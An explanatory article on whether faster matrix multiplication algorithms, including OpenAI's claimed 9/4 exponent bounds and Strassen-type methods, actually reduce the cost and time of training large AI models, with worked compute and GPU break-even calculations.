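# Do faster algorithms, such as faster matrix multiplication, make AI training cheaper and AI progress faster?

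## What a training run computes and where efficiency can enter

Most of the computation in training large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems, is matrix multiplication. During training, a network processes trillions of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A mid-sized language model has tens of billions of parameters. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the computing cost of a training run at the frontier of the field at about $500 million.

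In November 2026, OpenAI claimed to have settled how the number of operations needed to multiply matrices must grow as the matrices become very large. The claim renewed the hope that faster matrix multiplication would make AI training cheaper and progress faster, but NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* cautioned that AI tools would not suddenly become faster as a result. Understanding why, and which other improvements do shorten training, requires knowing what a training run computes.

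### Matrix products in a neural network

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The product of two matrices A and B has one entry for each pairing of a row of A with a column of B. Each entry is calculated by multiplying the numbers in the row and column pairwise and adding the results. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top-left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Computing all four entries takes eight multiplications and four additions.

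A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying a matrix with t rows and k columns by one with k rows and m columns gives a matrix with t × m entries. The schoolbook method computes each entry with about k multiplications and k additions, so the whole product takes about 2tkm FLOP. For two n-by-n matrices, this is about 2n³ FLOP, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight.

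A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each list has 8,192 numbers. A layer multiplies the list by a matrix of parameters to produce a new list. Chips process many tokens at once, with their lists stacked as the rows of a matrix, so this step multiplies two matrices. The simpler steps in between, such as rescaling the numbers, take only a few operations per number.

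Such matrices hold almost all of the model's parameters, according to the dimensions Meta published. Each of the 80 layers has three matrices of 8,192 by 28,672 entries, which together hold about 0.70 billion parameters. Four smaller matrices hold another 0.15 billion and are used for attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. The 80 layers total about 68 billion parameters, and the tables that convert between vocabulary and lists of numbers hold the remaining 2 billion or so.

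This design suits the hardware because larger matrices make it easier to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers from Google DeepMind, explains that the arithmetic needed to multiply square matrices grows with the cube of their size, while the data to be moved grows only with the square. According to the textbook, this largely explains why AI developers chose architectures built from matrix products.

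### The rule C ≈ 6ND

Training repeats two steps. In the first, the forward pass, the network turns a stretch of text into predictions of the next token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP.

The backward pass then works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error of those predictions. For every matrix product in the forward pass it needs two more of the same size. One combines the layer's inputs with the error signal at its output, and gives the correction for the parameters. The other combines the error signal with the parameters, and gives the error signal for the layer below. At 2 FLOP per parameter and token each, they bring the total to 6. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the computation C is therefore

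C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the rule by listing the operations of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. They left out the small terms, but also the step in which attention compares tokens with one another, which can become large. This step also consists of matrix products, but they involve no parameters, so a count of parameters misses it. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the ratio of this step's computation to the rest at the length of the text sequence divided by eight times the length of a token's list. For sequences of 8,192 tokens in a model like the one above, that is an eighth, and the step equals the rest only at about 64,000 tokens. A run can also restrict each token to comparisons within its own document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of a recent large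 run, puts the omitted share at about 2% with this restriction.

The rule is therefore accurate to within perhaps 10 or 15% for ordinary sequence lengths, which is close enough for most purposes. It is still the usual starting point. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, bases its count on the same factor of 6.

### From operations to days and chip-hours

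Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also works from the hardware side: computation equals training time, times the number of chips, times the peak rate of each chip, times utilisation. Turned round, this gives the length of a run, and a second line gives its cost:

time = C / (chips × peak rate × utilisation)

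cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak rate is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that rate that the training run achieves.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Chinchilla, an influential 2022 model, had the same number of parameters but was trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed less than a tenth as much computation. If the larger run uses 16,384 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, together they deliver about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish in about 960,000 seconds, or 11 days. That is 4.4 million chip-hours, so each extra dollar in the hourly price of a chip adds $4.4 million to the cost of the run.

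These hardware figures are close to those of a real training run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the number format Meta used, and Meta reported 41% utilisation for the main configuration with 16,384 chips.

If utilisation stays the same, the number of chips doesn't affect the cost of a training run, because twice as many chips finish in half the time and use the same number of chip-hours. But utilisation tends to fall slightly as chips are added. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43% to 41% because each group of chips had a smaller batch of text to work on.

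Other runs had rates well above or below this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how filtering training data affects a model's safety, reports 56% on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% on Nvidia's newer B300, or 18% including the warm-up after restarts. The last column below applies each rate to the example run.

| Run | Peak rate per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Achieved rate per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for the example run |
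|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, largest model | 989 | 41% | 400 | 4.4 million |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 989 | 56% | 558 | 3.1 million |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2,250 | 21% | about 470 | 3.7 million |

Utilisation alone is a poor guide to speed. Each chip in the Beam run does more computation per second than each chip in Meta's run, at half the utilisation, because the newer chip's peak speed is more than twice as high.

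Epoch AI says the chips fall far short of their peak speed because memory access is slow, data takes time to travel between chips, and work does not divide evenly among them. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems, also lists pauses to save the model's state, machines that lag behind the rest, and chips that slow down when they run hot. Some of the loss occurs inside kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as a matrix product. *Deep Ignorance* cites an estimate that even matrix products run on their own on an H100 reach at most about 80% of the chip's peak.

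### Operations counted and operations executed

Engineers usually calculate utilisation from training speed rather than by counting the operations the chips execute. They multiply the number of tokens processed per second by the FLOP that a formula such as 6ND assigns to each token, then divide by the chips' peak rate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) sets out this calculation and notes that the result reflects progress through the training text rather than the number of operations executed. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), a study of network architectures, calls the formula's count "nominal FLOPs" and warns that it may not match the computation a run requires. Nominal FLOP are therefore the operations a run would need with schoolbook matrix multiplication, whatever method the chips use.

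The two counts can differ in either direction. Many runs save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and computing them again in the backward pass, and the repeated work earns no credit in the nominal count. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, *MLSYSIM* quotes 57.8% utilisation by executed operations and 46.2% by nominal ones, so about a fifth of what the chips did was extra. A multiplication method that needs fewer operations than the schoolbook one would have the opposite effect. The nominal count would stay where it was and utilisation would rise, in principle even above 100%. It helps to split the term:

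utilisation = (executed rate / peak rate) × (nominal FLOP / executed FLOP)

For PaLM the two factors are 0.578 and 0.80.

### Three kinds of efficiency

Multiplying matrices with fewer arithmetic operations raises the ratio of nominal to executed FLOP. The classic example is Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The model, the training text and the value of C stay the same, but the chips do less arithmetic.

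Systems efficiency means completing the same nominal FLOP in less time or with less energy. FlashAttention, a kernel that Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by comparing tokens in blocks and never writing the full table of comparisons to memory. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence length, as How To Scale Your Model notes, but far less data has to move. The research group EleutherAI reports that FlashAttention raised the speed of its GPT-NeoX training software from 150 to 180 × 10^12 FLOP per second on each A100, an older Nvidia chip. In the time equation, that is a 20% gain in utilisation. Number formats with fewer digits also improve systems efficiency, but mainly by raising the peak rate.

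Algorithmic progress, as AI forecasters use the term, lowers C itself, the training computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, replaces one large block in each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can have many times more parameters while the number used for any one token, which is the N in 6ND, hardly changes. If the larger model learns more from the same computation, a smaller training run can match the old one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses this design as its example of an algorithmic innovation. Forecasters include such gains in "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

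A change can also affect D. Meta's new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 characters to 3.94. The same text then takes about a fifth fewer tokens, so a pass over it takes about a fifth fewer FLOP.

General writing tends to call all of this "efficiency" or "algorithmic efficiency". NDTV describes OpenAI's theorem as being about how efficiently computers can multiply matrices. IBM's *DeepSeek's new architecture and why it matters* describes a redesign of the network itself that could make training "much more efficient". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines algorithmic efficiency as a set of measures of the computational resources an algorithm uses to learn from data, such as memory and training time. Strassen's method, FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts could all qualify. But when Bengio and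 colleagues give a historical gain of 2 to 6 times a year, they mean chiefly that a given capability takes less computation to reach. Applying that rate to matrix multiplication would be a serious mistake.

### How much of a gain reaches the next level

Suppose a new method removes an eighth of the operations in every matrix product of the example run. If the chips performed the remaining operations at the same rate and nothing else took any time, the run would shrink from 11.1 days to 9.7 and from 4.4 million chip-hours to 3.8 million. At the same price per chip-hour, the cost would also fall by an eighth.

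Each of those conditions can fail. The new method may need more memory traffic, so that a kernel with fewer operations takes just as long. The kernel may account for only part of the run. The price of a chip-hour may change, or the developer may keep the budget fixed and train a larger model. A run that costs an eighth less also does not by itself make the model more capable or deliver it sooner. Evaluating a claimed gain therefore means estimating how much an improvement at each level improves the next, from the operation count to the kernel, the whole run, the bill and the model's capability.

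## Algorithms that multiply matrices with fewer operations

The schoolbook method calculates each entry of a matrix product separately. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen saved one multiplication in eight by sharing work between the entries. His result started the search for better methods, including the one in OpenAI's claim.

### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B, by calculating seven products and then adding and subtracting them to get the four entries of the result, C. A₁₂ means the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A, and the other entries of A, B and C are labelled the same way.

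| Products | Entries of the result |
|---|---|
| M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂) | C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ |
| M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁ | C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅ |
| M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) | C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄ |
| M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁) | C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆ |
| M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂ | |
| M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂) | |
| M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂) | |

Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the seven products 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left entry of the result is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as the schoolbook method gives.

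For single numbers, the method takes 25 operations instead of 12, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. It does better when the entries are themselves matrices. Any matrix with an even number of rows and columns can be split into four blocks, and Strassen's formulas hold for blocks as well as for numbers. With matrices, A times B generally differs from B times A, but the formulas always keep the factor from A on the left. Rybin's *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* gives this property as the reason such a method works at any matrix size.

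As blocks grow, multiplying them takes far more operations than adding them, since addition needs only one operation per entry. Removing one of the eight block multiplications therefore soon saves more operations than the 14 extra block additions require. Applying the method once reduces the total number of operations for matrices as small as 16 by 16, and by almost an eighth for very large ones.

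The method can also calculate each of the seven block products in the same way, by splitting the blocks again. After k rounds of splitting, 7^k products replace 8^k. A matrix with n = 2^k rows and columns reaches single numbers after k rounds, so the number of multiplications is

7^k = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807.

For n = 16,384, the length of a token's list of numbers in the largest Llama 3 model, the schoolbook method needs 4.4 trillion multiplications and Strassen's needs 0.68 trillion, or 6.5 times fewer. Strassen's extra additions offset much of this saving, so splitting for all 14 rounds takes about 7n^2.807 operations in total, only 1.9 times fewer than the schoolbook method. Stopping at 8-by-8 blocks and multiplying those the ordinary way reduces the total further, to 3.3 times fewer operations than the schoolbook method.

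### The exponent and its history

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size for the best possible method. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of all powers ρ for which some method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with at most a constant times n^ρ operations. The constant can be arbitrarily large but must be the same for every n.

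Any multiplication method gives an upper bound on the exponent ω, and Strassen's gives 2.807. The trivial lower bound is 2, because a method has to produce all n² entries of the result. Many researchers hoped that 2 was the true value. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted "the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

The table lists some of the upper bounds on ω since 1969. Its last column shows n³ divided by n^ω at n = 16,384, which is the factor by which the number of multiplications would fall if the constant factor were 1.

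| Year | Upper bound on ω | Method | n³ / n^ω at n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven products | 6.5 |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method | 157 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 428 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Refined laser method | 446 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Refined laser method | 447 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's polynomial method | 1,448 |

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the ideas behind these numbers. Around 1980, researchers found that an approximate method can be made exact without changing the exponent, as long as its error can be made as small as one likes. Arnold Schönhage then showed that computing two unrelated products together can take fewer multiplications than computing them separately. For example, multiplying every number in a list of four by every number in another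 list of four takes 16 multiplications, and adding up nine pairwise products takes nine more. Schönhage's approximate method does both with 17 multiplications instead of 25.

The laser method uses such combinations systematically. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* describes its two ingredients as a starting calculation that takes few operations and a proof that a great deal of matrix multiplication can be extracted from it. The starting calculation contains many small matrix products that share variables. The laser method discards parts of the calculation until the remaining products are independent, and Schönhage's theorem then converts them into a bound on ω.

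Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd chose a starting calculation so good that all the improvements of the next three decades came from analysing it more closely. Lowering the bound on the exponent from 2.3755 to 2.371177 took 36 years and would save only about 4% of the multiplications for 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, even if the constant factors were equal. Li also cites a 2015 proof by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall that a broad class of such analyses cannot lower the bound below 2.3078.

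### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

The August 2026 record was set with help from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic checker keeps those that work. In 2025, AlphaEvolve had already found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for two rounds of Strassen's method.

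Press reports often described this as the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years. Mentat's *Strassen, minus one* notes that DeepMind had claimed only to improve on the best known method "in this setting", and that the stronger claim appeared in later retellings. The setting matters because earlier methods had already used fewer than 49 multiplications in other settings. Winograd published a method in 1968 that takes 48 for ordinary numbers at this size, but it swaps the order of factors and so fails for blocks. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve's method works for blocks and for complex numbers, where the best known method had needed 49.

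Repeatedly splitting matrices into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and using 48 multiplications each time gives an exponent of log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79. This is slightly below Strassen's 2.807 but far above the record, which was already 2.3755 in 1990. At n = 16,384, seven rounds would need about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. However, the version DeepMind published uses complex numbers even when the input is real, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Neural networks use real numbers, so the published version does not directly save any work in training.

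### OpenAI's upper bound of 9/4

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, as part of a large collection of mathematics written by an unnamed internal model. NDTV gives the date as 2 October, while an announcement quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) places the bound in "the October 6 release". Most likely the manuscript is dated 2 October and OpenAI published the collection four days later. NDTV also attributes the value 2.371177 to the October paper, but that was the previous record.

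Li counts three OpenAI preprints leading to the result. One lowered the old record only slightly with the laser method, another reached 2.258 with a new technique, and the last lowered the bound to 9/4.

The proof of 9/4 starts from polynomials, which are expressions such as 1 + 2*x* that are completely determined by their coefficients (here 1 and 2). The ordinary way to multiply a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes *ab* multiplications. Interpolation takes only *a* + *b* − 1. It evaluates both polynomials at that many points, multiplies the two values at each point, and reconstructs the product from the results. Evaluation and reconstruction involve only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which can be ignored when calculating the exponent.

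Polynomial products are useful here because they contain matrix products. If one of two polynomials is a single number, their product is that number times the other's list of coefficients, which is the simplest kind of matrix product. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain how to break a large polynomial product down to this level. Suppose a polynomial f with a coefficients is multiplied by a much longer one with 3b + a − 1 coefficients. The lowest b coefficients of the longer polynomial can hold one short polynomial and the highest b another, so a single multiplication gives the product of f with each. The gap between them has room for a third product of a related kind. Repeating this step, along with another that trades polynomials of equal length for a longer and a shorter one, produces many small matrix products from a few polynomial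 products that take few operations.

These small products all share a factor, and this kind of overlap had limited the laser method since 1987. An index that numbers the rows in one product may number the columns in the next, so the products do not fit together into one large matrix product. Strassen, and later Coppersmith and Winograd, had to throw away much of the calculation to remove the conflict. Li argues that OpenAI's main contribution was a way to resolve it without this loss. His version, which he calls the untwisting lemma, turns a group of overlapping calculations of the same type into one larger matrix product, with an overhead that becomes negligible when the construction is repeated many times. Applying the lemma to Strassen's 1987 starting calculation lowers the bound from 2.479 to 2.322, already well below the August record.

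The method also covers rectangular matrices, which are more common than square ones in neural networks. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes little more than n² operations in the limit, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of entries in the result. They also prove that no combination of these ingredients can lower the bound for square matrices below 9/4.

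The upper bound is well supported. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October collection, reports that the proof has been formalised over the complex numbers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Outside mathematicians have also worked through the argument and written their own versions. Amanov and colleagues and Doğan and colleagues each extended it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Li gave a shorter proof. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, replaced the most abstract part with an explicit algorithm. These papers are preprints too, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), which uses the new bounds, describes both OpenAI's version and two independent proofs as "not peer-reviewed". But several groups of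 specialists and the proof checker would all have to have missed any serious error.

### The claimed lower bound

Proving a lower bound on ω means ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of, while an upper bound needs only one method that works. Before November 2026, no one had proved a lower bound above 2. OpenAI's preprint of 24 November, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, claims that ω is at least 9/4. If correct, this and the October result would make ω exactly 2.25.

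Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes the claim and the reaction to it. The claim covers every field and applies to formal arithmetic circuits, which are calculations that treat the matrix entries as variables and produce each entry of the result exactly. Scott Aaronson, a computational complexity researcher, was more surprised by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2 than by the specific value of 2.25.

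The proof works by contradiction and relies on a seemingly unrelated problem, checking whether a list contains any item twice. A network can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring items. In Kasanmascheff's account of the proof, an exponent below 9/4 would supply mathematical identities for compressing many such networks, each with its own list, into a single smaller one. Repeating the compression would shrink the network below the minimum size the paper derives for checking lists. Such a network cannot exist, so the exponent cannot be below 9/4.

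That minimum size may be a major discovery in its own right. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed it while reading the preprint. It implies that the number of logic gates a circuit needs grows more than proportionally with the list, to at least n(log n)^a for some positive constant a. Since the early 1970s, researchers had proved only bounds proportional to n for comparable problems and general circuits of this kind. This makes checking the proof more important. A mistake in the bound for lists would also remove the contradiction on which the claim about matrices depends.

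OpenAI has formalised part of the lower bound in Lean, but accounts differ on how much. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* cites documentation that limits the check to calculations without division. Kasanmascheff, writing a few days after the preprint appeared, reports that the formal result for the exponent also covers division. He adds that all three proof checkers used in an AI-assisted audit organised by Carlos Toledo accepted the division-free version. OpenAI may have extended the formalisation between the two accounts.

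The difference is minor for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division gives no advantage in calculations of this type over infinite fields such as the real numbers. A larger gap is that OpenAI, according to Kasanmascheff, lists a separate claim in the preprint as not formalised. That claim puts the minimum for multiplying two n-by-n matrices at n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for every n from 2 upwards.

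In a September 2026 preprint, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun argued that ω equals 2 over every field, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. According to Kasanmascheff, Sun writes the matrix product as a limit of simpler formulas and then recovers exact results by interpolation. The specialists who wrote about the upper bound in October and November still treated 9/4 as a breakthrough and 2.371177 or 2.371339 as the previous record, so they probably did not accept Sun's proof. A formal check also supports OpenAI's claim, and Kasanmascheff mentions none for Sun's.

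By early December 2026 the lower bound was therefore well supported but not settled. Kasanmascheff cites a search on 26 November that found no published assessment by outside mathematicians. Zamir and Williams have since read the preprint closely enough to find the result about lists, but Zamir called the text long and hard to follow. A separate preprint of 4 December, also not peer reviewed, states the bound for lists on its own. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts in its collection are raw research output and some may contain problems. A proof checker can exclude errors in the steps it covers, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and check the parts that no one has formalised.

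### Constants and matrices of practical size

None of this determines how much work a particular matrix product takes. Suppose a method needs c × n^2.25 multiplications, where c is a constant. The schoolbook method needs n³, so the new method needs fewer only if n^0.75 is greater than c. At n = 16,384, c has to be below about 1,450. If c is one million, n has to exceed 10^8. A matrix of that size has 10^16 entries, which at two bytes each would fill the memory of 250,000 H100 chips.

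No one has published a value of c for methods near 9/4. OpenAI's proof shows that such methods exist but doesn't construct one, and *What the Machine Invented* notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass constructs one, but he describes its constants as enormous and calls it "galactic", the usual term for an algorithm that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

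His formulas still give an idea of the scale. Pass's algorithm works like Strassen's, with a much larger block pattern in place of the 2-by-2 one. The pattern depends on a whole number, which Pass also calls c but which is written s here to keep it apart from the constant. For a given s, the algorithm can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(s − 1)) / log(1 + 2/s).

This approaches 9/4 as s grows. The smallest s that beats the August record is 10, which gives about 2.367. The construction then replaces matrices with about 12^(2d)/(d + 1) columns by matrices with 10^(2d) columns, where d is another whole number. The new matrices are narrower only if d is at least 5, at which point the original ones have more than 10 billion columns. The widest matrices inside the layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have 28,672 columns. A smaller construction may exist, but it would have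 to be many orders of magnitude smaller to matter for training.

The constants are also large for a more basic reason. Pass proves that for every γ above zero, there is an algorithm whose work grows no faster than n^(9/4 + γ). Each γ has its own algorithm and constant, and getting closer to 9/4 takes larger patterns. The exponent 2.25 is the limit of this sequence, and no single algorithm has to reach it.

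The lower bound also leaves a lot of room for improvement. At n = 16,384, the claimed minimum of n^(9/4)/2 is about 1.5 billion multiplications, while the schoolbook method uses 4.4 trillion. Even if OpenAI is right, the bound would allow a method with up to about 2,900 times fewer multiplications. Such a method may not exist, because the bound can be far below what is achievable. For 2-by-2 matrices, the bound is three multiplications, but the true minimum is seven. For 4-by-4 matrices, the bound is 12, and AlphaEvolve's method uses 48.

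The bound also doesn't count additions, so it holds however many a method uses but is less useful for estimating the total number of operations. In Strassen's method at n = 16,384, additions already outnumber multiplications by about six to one when the splitting continues down to single numbers. A method with 2,900 times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method could still need more operations in total.

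Both of OpenAI's bounds apply only to exact methods that work for all matrices, so the lower bound does not cover methods that accept a small error or that exploit zeros or other patterns in particular matrices. Training does not need exact products, since chips already round their results and networks still learn well.

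## Why fewer operations seldom save time on AI chips

Strassen's method saves operations even on fairly small matrices, but Nvidia's standard matrix libraries, cuBLAS and CUTLASS, use the schoolbook method. Jangda (2026) explains in *Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* that earlier versions of Strassen's method on Nvidia chips fell short of their theoretical speedup because they accessed memory too often or failed to compute while data was in transit.

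### How a chip multiplies matrices

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has two kinds of arithmetic units. Its matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, only multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. They provide the chip's peak rate of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. General-purpose units do everything else, including adding two matrices, at a much lower rate.

The H100 stores the matrices in main memory, which holds 80 GB and delivers about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. On-chip memory is much faster but holds only tens of megabytes, and a single 16,384-by-16,384 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes up 537 MB. A kernel therefore works in tiles. It loads a tile of each input matrix, multiplies the two in the matrix units, adds the product to a running total on the chip, and moves on to the next pair. It writes only the finished tile of the result back to main memory.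 With 128-by-128 tiles, each number loaded is used in 128 multiplications.

Adding two matrices allows no such reuse. The chip loads two numbers, adds them once and writes the sum back.

### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest rate a chip can reach:

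attainable rate = min(peak rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second. The attainable rate rises with arithmetic intensity until it levels off at the peak rate. On the H100, this happens at 989 / 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Below that intensity, the matrix units are idle part of the time.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 6n² bytes, two for each entry of the three matrices. The intensity is n/3 operations per byte, so matrices wider than about 900 can keep the H100's matrix units busy. Adding two matrices moves the same 6n² bytes for only n² operations, an intensity of 1/6 at any size. That low intensity limits the H100 to 0.56 × 10^12 additions per second, so each addition takes as long as about 1,800 operations in the matrix units.

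### The break-even size for Strassen's method

One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the 2n³ operations, or n³/4, which saves n³/(4P) seconds on a chip with peak rate P.

In return, the chip has to perform 18 block additions. (The schoolbook method also adds blocks, but its kernel does this in the running totals on the chip, at no extra cost in memory traffic.) Each block has n²/4 entries of two bytes, and each addition reads two blocks and writes one, so it moves 1.5n² bytes. All 18 move 27n² bytes, which takes 27n²/β seconds at a memory bandwidth of β. Strassen's method is faster only if

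n³/(4P) > 27n²/β, or n > 108 × P/β.

On the H100, the break-even size is about 32,000. For n = 16,384, the schoolbook method takes 8.9 milliseconds at the peak rate. Strassen's method cuts multiplication time by 1.1 milliseconds but takes 2.2 milliseconds for additions, so it is about 12% slower.

This calculation assumes that the matrix units and the memory run at their peak rates and that the chip does not add and multiply at the same time. Slower matrix units would lower the break-even size, and slower memory would raise it. Smaller number formats make little difference to it because going from 16 to 8 bits usually doubles the peak rate and halves the bytes per number, and these two effects cancel.

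What matters is the ratio of the peak rate to memory bandwidth:

| Chip | Peak rate, 16-bit (10^12 FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (10^12 bytes/s) | FLOP per byte | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 31,900 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 22,300 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 30,400 |
| H20 | 148 | 4 | 37 | 4,000 |

The H20 is a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. It has only 15% of the H100's peak rate but slightly faster memory, so Strassen's method saves time on much smaller matrices than it does on the H100. Most recent successes with Strassen-type methods were on this chip.

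### Matrix sizes in language models

The matrix products in a language model are rarely square. One dimension is the number of tokens the chip processes together, and the other two are the dimensions of the layer's parameter matrix. *CUDA-L2* (2025), a system that writes matrix kernels automatically, covers dimensions from 64 to 16,384, a range it treats as typical of open models, but the widest matrices inside the layers of the largest Llama 3 model are 16,384 by 53,248.

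However, Meta split each layer's matrices across eight chips, so each chip multiplies by a piece with only 16,384 by 6,656 entries. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time, the schoolbook product takes 1.81 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate. One level of Strassen's method would save 0.23 milliseconds but need 0.74 milliseconds for additions, making the product 28% slower. On an H20, the schoolbook product takes 12.1 milliseconds, and one level of Strassen's method would make it 7% faster, because it would save 1.5 milliseconds and need only 0.6 for additions.

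Fast algorithms help less with rectangular matrices because the arithmetic they save depends on the product of all three dimensions, while the data they move depends on the areas of the matrices. Making one dimension ten times shorter cuts the saving by a factor of ten, but one of the three matrices keeps its full size. Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, likewise found the overhead of moving data most noticeable for matrices that are far from square.

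*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a Strassen-type method for a matrix product only when it estimates that this will be faster than the schoolbook method. With 8-bit numbers on an H20 chip, it selected a Strassen-type method for 97.9% of the parameter-matrix layers in HunyuanVideo, a video generator. The share was 85.7% in Qwen3.5-397B and 57.7% in DeepSeek-R1, two mixture-of-experts language models, which divide their parameters among many smaller matrices.

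### Fusing the additions into the kernel

Programmers can reduce memory traffic by fusing steps, which means carrying out several while the data is on the chip. Strassen's formulas use each block of A in several sums, and a simple program reloads the block for each sum. FalconGEMM loads each block once and forms all the sums that need it. It also performs the final additions inside the multiplication kernel, so the seven products never go to main memory.

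The table applies the cost formulas of Zhu and colleagues to one level of Strassen's method with square matrices of 16-bit numbers.

| Treatment of the additions | Bytes moved | Break-even n, H100 | Break-even n, H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 separate additions | 27n² | 31,900 | 4,000 |
| Each block loaded once per stage | 16.5n² | 19,500 | 2,400 |
| Final additions also fused | 13n² | 15,400 | 1,900 |
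| Sums of parameters also prepared in advance | 7.5n² | 8,900 | 1,100 |

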